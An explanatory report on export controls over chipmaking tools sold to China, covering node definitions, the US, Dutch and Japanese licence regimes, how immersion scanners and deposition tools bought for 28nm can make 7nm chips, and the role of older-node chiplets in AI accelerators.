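# Export controls on older chipmaking tools, China's mature-node capacity and chiplets for AI

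## What are mature-node chips, chipmaking tools and chiplets?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan use export controls, a set of licence rules, to limit which chipmaking tools their companies may sell to chip factories in China. The limits are tightest on tools for the newest chips. Companies may still sell most tools for older chips, at 28 nanometres (nm) and above, to most Chinese buyers. These older chips run cars, household goods, industrial equipment and many weapons, but their connection to artificial intelligence (AI) is not obvious.

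Some tools suited to mature-node chips can also make more advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML sells the NXT:1980i, a machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon and suits a 28nm factory well. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that the same machine can produce 7nm chips, though less efficiently and with more rejects. 7nm chips can serve as AI processors. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported a count of 343 machines of this general type in China, including 270 ASML models that can produce 7nm processors.

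A second route into AI does not require finer printing. An AI processor today is a package of several pieces of silicon, some of which can come from an older process, so a factory that never makes anything below 28nm could supply part of one. This poses a different problem for export control. An inspector who found 7nm wafers in a declared 28nm factory would have caught a misuse, but making 28nm wafers for an AI processor would be consistent with the use the buyer declared for the machine.

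### Nodes, and why 28nm is the usual line

A node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Newer nodes have smaller numbers (90nm, 65nm, 40nm, 28nm, 16/14nm, 7nm, 5nm, 3nm), and each step packs more transistors, the switches that do a chip's work, into the same area. The number once corresponded to a real dimension, but since the late 1990s it has been a marketing label. Neither the transistor gates nor the wiring of a 28nm chip measures 28nm.

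The industry usually calls logic chips "mature" if they are made at 28nm or older, partly because of the shape of the transistor. Down to 28nm, chipmakers built planar transistors, in which current runs through a flat channel with the controlling gate on top. At 16/14nm they moved to the FinFET, whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin so that the gate can wrap around three sides of it. FinFETs required new process steps and cost more to make. The 28nm process, in production since 2010, had the lowest cost per logic gate for years, and designers who didn't need more speed had little reason to move to a newer process.

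US subsidy law uses the same line. Under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip factories, a "legacy" logic chip is one of the 28nm generation or older with planar transistors, according to the eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*. A chip that uses advanced three-dimensional packaging, for example one bonded directly to another chip, does not count as legacy whatever its node, and this exception bears on the second route.

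The House Select Committee sorts logic chips into three classes: "advanced" (16/14nm or below), "foundational" (above that and up to 40nm) and "legacy" (above 40nm). A 28nm chip is foundational under the committee's definition but legacy under the CHIPS Act, so "legacy" capacity may refer to different factories in different documents.

US rules on chipmaking tools draw a single line, at 16/14nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Its *Definitions of Terms* classes a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or is made on a 16/14nm or newer process, and sets separate thresholds for memory. Node names are only labels, so BIS ties them to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap.

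| Logic process | House Select Committee on the CCP | CHIPS Act rule in the eCFR | Bureau of Industry and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14nm and below | Advanced | Not legacy | Advanced-node |
| 22nm and 20nm, planar | Foundational | Not legacy | Not advanced-node |
| 28nm and 40nm, planar | Foundational | Legacy | Not advanced-node |
| 65nm, 90nm and older | Legacy | Legacy | Not advanced-node |

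### One wafer through a fab

Tools account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, or fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to the US House of Representatives. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, but most of them are used in one short cycle that the fab repeats many times.

The cycle starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. A deposition tool coats it with a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal. Some deposition tools build the film one atomic layer at a time, and one layer too many or too few can ruin a production run. A machine called a track then spreads a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, over the film. Next, a lithography scanner shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto the photoresist, one section at a time,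 until it has covered the wafer. The track then develops the photoresist, washing some areas away and leaving others.

An etching tool, usually using a plasma (ionised gas), now cuts into the film wherever the resist is gone. Cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist. At some stages an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Inspection and measuring tools look for defects and check the overlay, which is how well each new pattern lines up with the ones beneath it.

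The wafer then goes through the cycle again. Early cycles form the transistors, and later ones form the metal wiring above them. A modern 7nm logic chip requires more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. When the last layer is done, workers test the wafer and saw it into separate chips, or dies. The yield is the share of dies that work.

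Much of this equipment is used for both old and new nodes. A cleaning tool or deposition chamber in a 28nm fab may do the same job in a 7nm fab, and export-control specialists call such machines node-agnostic. Deposition is especially important because chipmakers can use deposited films, as well as extra exposures, to divide a printed pattern into finer lines.

### Dry, immersion and extreme-ultraviolet lithography

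Lithography is the step that most directly limits how fine a pattern can be. A standard formula gives the limit:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is half the distance between repeating lines (the half-pitch), λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

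Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193nm or longer. A dry DUV scanner has air between the lens and the wafer, and its numerical aperture (NA) reaches about 0.93, so at 193nm the smallest half-pitch it can print in a single exposure is about 52nm. An immersion scanner fills that gap with purified water, which bends light more than air does. This raises the NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5nm light, so their theoretical limit is about 10nm even with an NA of only 0.33.

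The tightest wiring in a typical 28nm process has a half-pitch of about 45nm, which is too fine for one dry exposure but comfortable for one immersion exposure. At 7nm the half-pitch is about 20nm, which an immersion scanner can reach only by multi-patterning, the use of several exposures or deposited films to make one fine layer. A 28nm fab therefore needs immersion scanners, so a Chinese buyer who gives 28nm production as the purpose is giving a plausible reason. But the buyer could also use the same scanners to make more advanced chips.

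EUV avoids most of that extra work, but each machine costs $150 million to $400 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute report. Nearly every material absorbs EUV's 13.5nm light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors instead of lenses, inside a vacuum. It makes the light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. Even the most advanced chips still need DUV machines, which McGuire described as the workhorses that pattern most layers of every modern chip.

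Wafers come in two main sizes, 200mm and 300mm across. The larger has 2.25 times the area, so it yields more than twice as many dies for each pass through the tools. Fabs widely use 300mm wafers from about 90nm down, and the House committee found that foundational and advanced fabs use only that size. Wafer size therefore distinguishes 28nm production from most of the oldest production, but not from 7nm. It also complicates the statistics, since chipmakers often report their output in 200mm equivalents. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 3.03 million 200mm-equivalent wafers in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.35 million if counted as 300mm wafers.

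### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre chips are the best-known examples, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese one. An accelerator is an assembly with four main parts, though people call it a chip.

The compute dies do the arithmetic, mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and they benefit the most from an advanced node. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the compute dies and feed them data quickly enough to keep them busy. Input/output circuits carry data between the compute dies, the memory, other accelerators and the rest of the computer. Packaging joins these parts into one unit.

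A designer can put the input/output circuits on the compute die or on a separate chiplet. A chiplet is a small chip designed to be joined with others in one package so that they work as a single device. Each chiplet can come from a different node and a different factory.

Many such packages also contain an interposer, a layer of silicon or other material that lies under the chiplets and carries the dense wiring between them. Its wires are much coarser than those inside a compute die, so a fab can make it with older tools.

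BIS's rules on AI chips already account for packages that mix old and new dies. One of the tests is "performance density", a processor's total computing performance divided by the area of its logic dies. Under the rule text in the Federal Register (2025), only dies with non-planar transistors count towards that area, so a 28nm die, which has planar transistors, adds nothing. If it did count, a designer could lower the calculated density, perhaps below the licence threshold, by adding cheap old dies to the package.

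Analysts disagree about what China most lacks for making AI accelerators. Fedasiuk and Torres list three bottlenecks (logic dies, memory and packaging) and consider logic the most consequential. The House committee cites assessments that the supply of HBM is the limit. Neither account includes a shortage of mature-node logic. This is a reason for caution about the second route, because an accelerator can need a part whose supply doesn't limit production.

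### The companies

Five toolmakers hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, has about 83% of the market for lithography machines, and the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon compete with it in older types. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes tracks as well as deposition, etching and cleaning tools. The other three are American. Applied Materials covers most kinds of tool except lithography and tracks, Lam Research concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA makes inspection and measuring equipment.

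SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is a Chinese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It ranks second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that do only this, according to 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. It makes China's most advanced logic chips and many older ones. Some of the older chips already go into AI hardware, in more minor roles than the chiplet route would give them. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported that the company's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited part of its record revenue of $3.19 billion to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips.

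Hua Hong is a foundry for specialty products such as microcontrollers, flash memory and power devices. It runs 200mm and 300mm fabs in Shanghai and Wuxi, and 300mm wafers brought in 70.7% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor's *华虹宏力半导体有限公司二零二六年第三季度业绩公布* (2026).

Huawei, the telecommunications company, is China's largest chip designer and relies on SMIC to make its chips. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reported that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor was the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis judged its performance close to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. CXMT is the leading Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers. HBM is made from DRAM, and CXMT plans to produce it in volume. YMTC is the leading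 Chinese maker of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off.

China also has its own toolmakers, which held 14% of the domestic market in 2023. The House committee wrote in October 2025 that China had yet to produce a commercially viable DUV machine, and McGuire estimated a month later that a fab equipped only with Chinese tools could probably make chips no more advanced than 90nm. But DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology had delivered its first five immersion scanners for trials at 28nm. That is a small number compared with the 343 in Shilov's count.

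## Which tools may be sold to Chinese chipmakers?

A US country-wide control requires toolmakers to get a licence before selling any Chinese fab a tool on a fairly short list. A separate end-user control requires a licence for almost any tool sold to named companies or to fabs that make advanced-node chips. An ordinary 28nm fab can therefore buy most American equipment without a licence, while suppliers to a 7nm fab need one for almost all of it. US law largely leaves Dutch and Japanese exporters to their own governments, which mainly control exports through lists of tools.

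### The US rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set up the system on 7 October 2022. It required licences for a first list of tools essential to making advanced-node chips, for goods going to Chinese fabs that made such chips, and for certain kinds of help that Americans gave those fabs. The agency's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, lengthened the list and moved it into an existing export classification, 3B001. It also added limits on DUV scanners based on how accurately they align one chip layer with another.

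The next big revision came on 2 December 2024, though toolmakers had until 31 December to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two more classifications, 3B993 and 3B994, for tools that help make advanced-node chips but also have ordinary uses in older fabs. It also extended US law to many tools that foreign companies make abroad. Also on 2 December, the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

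The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seemed less active for most of the period from January 2025 to mid-2026 than in the previous four years, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS tightened some controls, retreated from other proposals and took longer over licence applications. A January 2025 BIS rule, mostly about foundries and packaging firms, also amended parts of the December 2024 rule. In 2026 the agency restricted tool shipments to two plants of the foundry Hua Hong by letter, not by a new rule.

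### Country-wide and end-user controls

Under the country-wide control, an American seller needs a licence to sell a tool on BIS's list within 3B001, or in one related entry in 3B002, to any buyer in China, even a fab that makes nothing newer than 90nm. When no end-user control applies to the buyer, BIS decides case by case whether to grant the licence. For Chinese fabs that make advanced-node chips, it starts from a presumption of denial.

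The end-user control depends on the customer, and can cover a fab because of the chips it makes. An American company needs a licence to supply a Chinese fab that it knows produces advanced-node chips, even for an ordinary cleaning tool or a spare part. The test covers memory as well as logic. Flash memory counts as advanced-node if it has at least 128 layers, and DRAM counts if its memory cells are small or dense enough. BIS used to measure DRAM by half-pitch, but changed the test in December 2024 because memory makers could raise density in other ways, such as stacking, without crossing the old threshold.

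The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies this test building by building, so one company can have a restricted fab and an unrestricted one on the same site. If a bridge or tunnel allows production to cross between the two, BIS tells sellers to treat them as a single facility unless it has issued an opinion clearing the older one. It also tells sellers to stop and investigate when a mature-node fab orders equipment designed for advanced nodes. Moving a tool to a new user or a new use inside China counts as a separate transfer, which may need its own licence.

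BIS can also apply the end-user control to a fab by naming it on the Entity List. It attached a designation called Footnote 5 to nine of the organisations it added in December 2024 and to seven existing entries. Footnote 5 identifies companies that BIS believes support, or could support, China's advanced-node production. For these companies, the controls also cover foreign-made tools that US law would otherwise not reach.

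A separate control protects the toolmakers' lead over Chinese competitors. Sellers need a licence to supply a Chinese company with any item on the US control list if it will be used to develop or produce chipmaking tools, including many less advanced ones. BIS made a temporary exception for Chinese workshops that make parts at the direction of American or allied toolmakers. Under the December 2024 rule, that exception expires on 31 December 2026.

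### What 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994 cover

BIS gives each type of controlled product a code that determines which layer applies. The tools that BIS put on its country-wide list under 3B001 are those it considers specific to advanced nodes. BIS wrote that the tools under 3B993 and 3B994 also have "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production" and so do not justify a country-wide licence requirement.

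| Classification | Deposition tools | Examples of other tools | Chinese buyers for whom a US exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001, country-wide list | Tools for the smallest metal contacts and wires, transistor-gate metals and the most advanced insulating films | EUV scanners and the most accurate immersion scanners | All |
| 3B993 | Tools for certain insulating films, carbon masks and DRAM insulators | Less accurate immersion scanners, some etching, annealing, cleaning and inspection tools | Footnote 5 companies and advanced-node fabs |
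| 3B994 | None | Some ion implanters and tools that measure three-dimensional structures | Footnote 5 companies and advanced-node fabs |

BIS controlled deposition equipment long before 2022 but later dropped those controls because the technology had moved on and foreign suppliers also sold such equipment. The new controls are much narrower. Many of the 3B001 entries concern a chip's contacts and lowest wires, the metal connections that carry current to the transistors. As these shrink, their electrical resistance rises and limits the whole chip's performance, so advanced fabs use metals such as cobalt, ruthenium and molybdenum, or fill the gaps with unusually pure tungsten. Selling tools designed for those jobs to any Chinese buyer requires a licence. The same applies to tools that deposit, one atomic layer at a time, the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage, and to tools that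 put certain insulators between wires less than 24nm apart, measured from one wire to the next.

The 3B993 entries describe more general equipment. One covers machines that coat many vertically stacked wafers at once with films containing silicon and carbon. Another covers tools for carbon hard masks, the tough films that protect parts of the wafer during etching. The Bureau of Industry and Security called these masks critical for multi-patterning, the technique that fabs without EUV use to make 7nm chips. But it applied the country-wide control only to plasma-based tools that make especially thick and dense carbon films, and left other carbon-mask tools under the end-user control.

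Sometimes tools for the same job are classified differently depending on how deep and narrow a hole they can work in. DRAM makers, for example, line extremely narrow holes in the memory cells with an insulator. A tool for holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide can fall under 3B001, while one for holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide can fall under 3B993. BIS also sets conditions on the material and the method for both classifications.

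A deposition tool that fits none of these descriptions, such as one for ordinary insulating or metal films, is not subject to the country-wide licence requirement. Its maker still needs a licence to send it to an advanced-node fab or a company on the Entity List.

### Where overlay accuracy draws the line

For immersion scanners, BIS uses a measure called dedicated chuck overlay. This is the overlay error between two patterns that the same machine prints with the wafer on the same chuck, the stage that holds it. Raaijmakers described ASML's test, in which the scanner prints a grid of 49 marks in each exposure field, prints another set in the next layer, and compares their positions. ASML's NXT:2050, one of its newer immersion scanners, had maximum errors of 0.7 to 0.8nm on its best test wafers.

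Overlay matters most when a fab divides one layer into several exposures, since each has to fit between the lines of the last. BIS therefore uses it to sort scanners that can print finely enough to matter:

- With an overlay of 1.50nm or less, a scanner falls under 3B001 and the country-wide control.
- With an overlay above 1.50nm and up to 2.4nm, it falls under 3B993 and the end-user control.
- With an overlay above 2.4nm, it falls under neither.

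ASML specifies an overlay of 1.6nm or better for its *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*. This puts the machine outside the country-wide control by 0.1nm, less than the width of a silicon atom. The 1.6nm figure is an upper limit, so an individual machine may perform better.

The 1.50nm line separates newer scanners from older ones more clearly than it separates advanced fabs from mature ones. ASML markets a later model of the same family, the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, for layers in "both advanced and mature semiconductor nodes".

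### How US law reaches foreign-made tools

US export law applies to American goods even after they leave the country, but it does not automatically cover foreign goods, such as a scanner built in the Netherlands or a deposition tool built in Japan. A foreign direct product rule extends the law to foreign goods that depend on US technology. BIS wrote two such rules for chipmaking tools in December 2024, one for each layer of control.

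The first rule supports the country-wide control. It covers foreign-made versions of the tools on the 3B001 list when the seller knows they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The second rule supports the end-user control. It applies when a Footnote 5 company is the buyer or has any other part in the deal, and it covers a much wider range of tools, including 3B993, 3B994 and many older kinds.

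In both cases the tool must also have a link to US technology. It has one if its maker developed it directly from certain US technology or software, if the plant that made it relies on equipment derived from such technology, or if it contains a part from such a plant. Nearly every chipmaking tool meets the last test, because modern tools contain many chips. Chip factories around the world use American tools, so the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to presume that any foreign tool containing even one chip meets the test.

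BIS then exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. It explained that these countries' governments belong to international export-control groups and have the authority to control the important tools themselves. A Dutch or Japanese company that ships from its home country therefore needs no US licence under either rule. The two biggest foreign equipment suppliers are in exempt countries, so the rules affect companies elsewhere most.

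The exemption does not cover Chinese-owned companies that ship from an exempt country, and it only partly covers Dutch or Japanese companies that ship from elsewhere. For example, a Japanese toolmaker needs a US licence to send a 3B993 tool to a Footnote 5 fab from Singapore, but not from Japan. It also needs a licence to transfer such a tool to that fab from stock it already holds in China for another customer. Countries outside the 33 can avoid the country-wide rule by adopting equivalent controls, which means listing the same tools and judging licence applications by the same policy.

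### Restrictions on American staff

US law also restricts what people and companies may do, wherever the machine was made. Since 12 October 2022, "US persons" (US citizens, permanent residents and companies) have needed a licence to support the production of advanced-node chips in China. They also need a licence to help supply China with any tool that matches the 3B001 country-wide list, even if the tool is outside US jurisdiction and the buyer is a mature-node fab.

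Read literally, the 2022 rule could have barred an American engineer at a Dutch company from work that a Dutch colleague could legally do. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the rule so that Americans could keep working for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries. The agency advised that American employees of other foreign companies can comply by staying out of the restricted work.

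### The Dutch and Japanese lists

The Netherlands announced controls on 30 June 2023 and brought them into force on 1 September. Baker McKenzie (2023) explained that exporters need a licence to send listed equipment anywhere outside the European Union. Exporters apply to Dutch Customs, and the trade minister is responsible for the decision. The regulation defines the listed equipment by its technology or by a performance threshold (English text in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*). Like the American country-wide control, it is based on a list, but it covers more countries because it is not aimed at a particular group of them.

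The 2023 Dutch rule on lithography covered the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, but not the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. A few weeks later, the United States required licenses for those two models if they were going to advanced-node logic production. Foreign goods normally fall outside US export law if American parts make up only a small share of their value, but BIS set that threshold at zero for scanners with an overlay between 1.50nm and 2.4nm going to such production. The zero threshold would not apply if the exporting country put such scanners on its own control list.

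On 7 September 2024, the Netherlands began requiring a licence to export ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography machines. The Dutch government gave security as the reason (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). ASML (2024) said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to ship these machines. The change also made the licence requirement broader, because the US rule covered only shipments to advanced fabs, while the Dutch rule applies whatever the customer intends to make.

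The practical effect of a Dutch licence requirement has varied by model. After the 2023 rule, ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect scanners of the NXT:2000 series from 2024 onwards, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. For those machines, the requirement worked much like a ban. For the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, it let the Dutch government examine each buyer, and the government can approve a sale to one fab and refuse a sale to another. The Netherlands later revised its technical list again to make it more precise and up to date, as a translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* shows.

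On 23 July 2023, Japan added 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment to its export control list, including immersion scanners and deposition, etching, cleaning and annealing tools. Like the Dutch rule, Japan's rule does not single out China.

Neither list covers everything that the American end-user control does. A commenter on the 2022 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that no ally had imposed similar limits on its own people's support for advanced fabs. BIS did not dispute this in its reply. If a tool is not on the Japanese list, its maker may be free to sell it to a 7nm fab that an American competitor cannot supply.

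### Letters about Hua Hong in 2026

BIS can also restrict a particular customer without writing a rule. It sends companies an "is-informed" letter saying that they now need a licence for certain sales. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent such letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and others about tools and materials for two Hua Hong plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). US officials believed the plants might be involved in making China's most advanced chips.

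The letters matter here because Hua Hong mainly makes mature-node specialty chips. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reported that Hua Hong's affiliate Huali had begun developing 7nm chips at one site, with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Even without a letter, the end-user control covers a fab that starts making 7nm chips, but only if the seller knows about it. The letters remove any doubt for the companies that receive them, but they do not change what Dutch or Japanese law allows.

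### One scanner and two deposition tools

An example shows the combined effect. Suppose two fabs each want three tools: a Dutch NXT:1980i, an American deposition tool in class 3B993, and a similar Japanese deposition tool. One is a 7nm fab with a Footnote 5 listing, and the other is unlisted and makes nothing newer than 28nm. Each toolmaker ships from its home country and knows what the fabs produce. The Dutch and Japanese tools have too little American content to come under US law in other ways, and no American employee's work needs a licence.

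| Tool | Sold to the listed 7nm fab | Sold to the unlisted 28nm fab |
|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1980i | Dutch licence needed; no US licence | Dutch licence needed; no US licence |
| American deposition tool, 3B993 | US licence needed | No licence needed |
| Japanese deposition tool | Japanese licence needed if the tool is on the 2023 list; no US licence | Japanese licence needed if the tool is on the 2023 list; no US licence |

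Only the American tool has a different legal requirement for each fab. For the scanner, the outcomes will differ only if the Dutch government decides the two applications differently. If the Japanese tool is not on Japan's control list, neither sale needs a list-based licence. If the American tool were instead a deposition tool specific to advanced nodes and on the country-wide 3B001 list, it would need a US licence for both fabs, though the sale to the 28nm fab could still be approved after a case-by-case review.

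### A deliberate choice to spare mature production

The 28nm fab's freedom in this example is deliberate. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its method as a "scalpel approach", and its changes to individual entries fit that description. After a commenter pointed out that an entry in the 2022 list could cover tungsten deposition tools that fabs had used at 90nm and larger nodes for more than two decades, BIS rewrote the entry. In several others it replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar words, because a tool for older nodes might be capable of an advanced process it was not designed for.

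The December 2024 rule tightened controls on advanced fabs, but it also moved seven types of tool from 3B001 to 3B993 because mature fabs commonly used them. The seven included two kinds of deposition tool, an etching tool and the class of scanner to which the NXT:1980i belongs. Before the change, an American maker of one of those deposition tools needed a licence to sell it to any Chinese fab. Afterwards, it needed one only for customers under the end-user control.

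BIS even created an exception for mature-node fabs on the Entity List. Sellers can supply older equipment to a listed fab without an individual licence if the fab does not currently make advanced-node chips and its entry on the list allows this. Only one organisation qualified at first. Sellers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced-node chips. BIS expected to receive 306 advance notices a year. Sellers may not use the exception to supply anything in 3B001, 3B993 or 3B994, or to service the more restricted tools that the fab already owns.

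## Can tools bought for 28nm make more advanced chips?

Many tools bought for 28nm can make more advanced chips, and immersion scanners are the clearest example. A 28nm fab uses an immersion scanner to print wiring with a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of about 90nm. A 7nm fab can use the same machine to print a pitch of about 80nm, then use deposition and etching tools to turn each printed line into two. The 7nm fab needs more processing steps around the scanner, and it has to align each pattern more accurately with the one before.

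### What one exposure can print

The formula for the half-pitch, k₁ × λ / NA, gives a scanner's theoretical limit when k₁ is 0.25. Working fabs stay a little above that minimum. They can lower k₁ by controlling how the light strikes the mask, as ASML explains. With k₁ at 0.28, the two kinds of 193nm scanner compare as follows:

- An immersion scanner prints a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193nm / 1.35, or about 40nm. The pitch is 80nm.
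- A dry scanner prints a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193nm / 0.93, or about 58nm. The pitch is 116nm.

The immersion figure is close to the manufacturer's specification. ASML lists the NXT:1980Fi's resolution as 38nm, which implies a k₁ of about 0.27. Newer immersion scanners do not print finer lines in one exposure. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* describes that machine's numerical aperture of 1.35 as the highest in the industry, and the older NXT:1980 models have the same aperture. The newer machines' main advantage is that they align one pattern with another more accurately.

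SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* listed in 2023 the tightest wiring pitches of three processes at Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry. The table adds a typical 28nm process and shows how far a fab would have to divide a printed pattern to reach each pitch. The number in brackets is the k₁ the exposure would need. A lower k₁ is harder to achieve, and anything below 0.25 is impossible.

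| Process | Tightest wiring pitch | With an immersion scanner | With a dry 193nm scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 28nm | 90nm | One exposure (0.31) | Divide by two (0.43) |
| TSMC 16nm | 64nm | Divide by two (0.45) | Divide by two (0.31) |
| TSMC 7nm | 40nm | Divide by two (0.28) | Divide by four (0.39) |
| TSMC 5nm | 28nm | Divide by four (0.39) | Divide by four (0.27) |

An EUV scanner doesn't need pitch division. Its single-exposure resolution is 13nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, so it can print a 26nm pitch directly.

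ASML also designed its immersion scanners for nodes more advanced than 28nm. Electronic Design's *ASML ships new immersion lithography platform* (2015) reported that ASML had launched the NXT:1980Di for "increasingly demanding multiple-patterning performance requirements". An earlier model was meant for double and multiple patterning at nodes below 20nm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*. Neither machine needs to be converted to make chips more advanced than 28nm.

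### Two ways to divide a pattern

In the simpler method of multi-patterning, the fab exposes the layer more than once. It prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the scanner's limit, but the combined pattern is twice as fine.

The weakness of this method is alignment. If the finished lines should be 20nm wide with 20nm gaps, but the second set lands 3nm too far to the right, every line in that set has a 23nm gap on its left and a 17nm gap on its right. The error can cause a short circuit or make some wires slower than the designer expected. A third or fourth exposure adds another chance of misalignment.

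The other method, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure to create the lines. To get a 40nm pitch from an 80nm one, the fab goes through five steps:

1. The scanner prints lines at an 80nm pitch. Etching transfers them into a temporary layer and trims each to a width of 20nm. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. A deposition tool covers the mandrels and the gaps between them with a film 20nm thick.
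3. An etching tool cuts straight down. It clears the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor of the gaps but leaves it standing against the sides.
4. A different etch removes the mandrels. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain where each mandrel stood.
5. The fab etches the spacers' pattern into the layer below.

This produces 20nm lines with 20nm gaps, twice as many lines as the scanner printed. For quadruple patterning, the fab uses the first spacers as mandrels for a second set of spacers, which divides the original pitch by four.

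Spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, so the fab needs extra exposures to cut the loops into separate wires and must align those cuts with the spacers. The method works best for regular, parallel lines, and fabs usually have to make small contact holes by repeated exposure instead.

### Why deposition matters as much as the scanner

In the spacer method, the thickness of the film sets the width of the line. If the film in the example is 21nm thick instead of 20nm, every line is 21nm wide, however well the scanner performed. The gaps where a mandrel stood stay at 20nm, but those between neighbouring pairs of spacers shrink to 18nm. Errors in printing and trimming the mandrels change the gaps but not the width of the lines. For example, a mandrel 1nm too wide produces gaps that alternate between 21nm and 19nm.

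A fab making 7nm chips needs a film that is equally thick on the top and sides of a mandrel and at the centre and edge of a wafer. Atomic layer deposition suits this because it adds only about a tenth of a nanometre per cycle. The etching tool then has to remove film from the horizontal surfaces without thinning the vertical ones. In quadruple patterning, errors from the first round carry over into the second.

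China already has hundreds of immersion scanners, so controls on new scanners cannot stop a 28nm fab from moving its existing ones to 7nm work. Controls on deposition tools can still limit that work. Each halving of the pitch requires another deposited film and several more etches, so the fab would soon run short of suitable chambers. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* similarly reports that etching and measurement equipment has to become more sophisticated as a fab adds patterning steps.

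But spacers are also an ordinary part of a 28nm chip. Planar transistors have thin insulating walls along the sides of their gates, and fabs form these walls by the same sequence of coating and vertical etching. A mature fab therefore has a good reason to order a tool that deposits silicon oxide or silicon nitride. This helps explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted special cases such as dense carbon masks but not most deposition tools for mature fabs.

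### SMIC's 7nm chips

TSMC and SMIC have both made 7nm chips without EUV, so the method was proven in industry before Chinese firms had to depend on it. SMIC was selling such chips by 2022, using a process that analysts call N+1. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) recounts that N+1's successor, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. Nearly two years later, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, still found N+2 in a new Huawei laptop, despite rumours of a 5nm process.

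SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared at the end of 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had used it to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max phone. N+3 was denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Process names are an unreliable guide here, since some people had expected N+3 to be SMIC's 5nm process.

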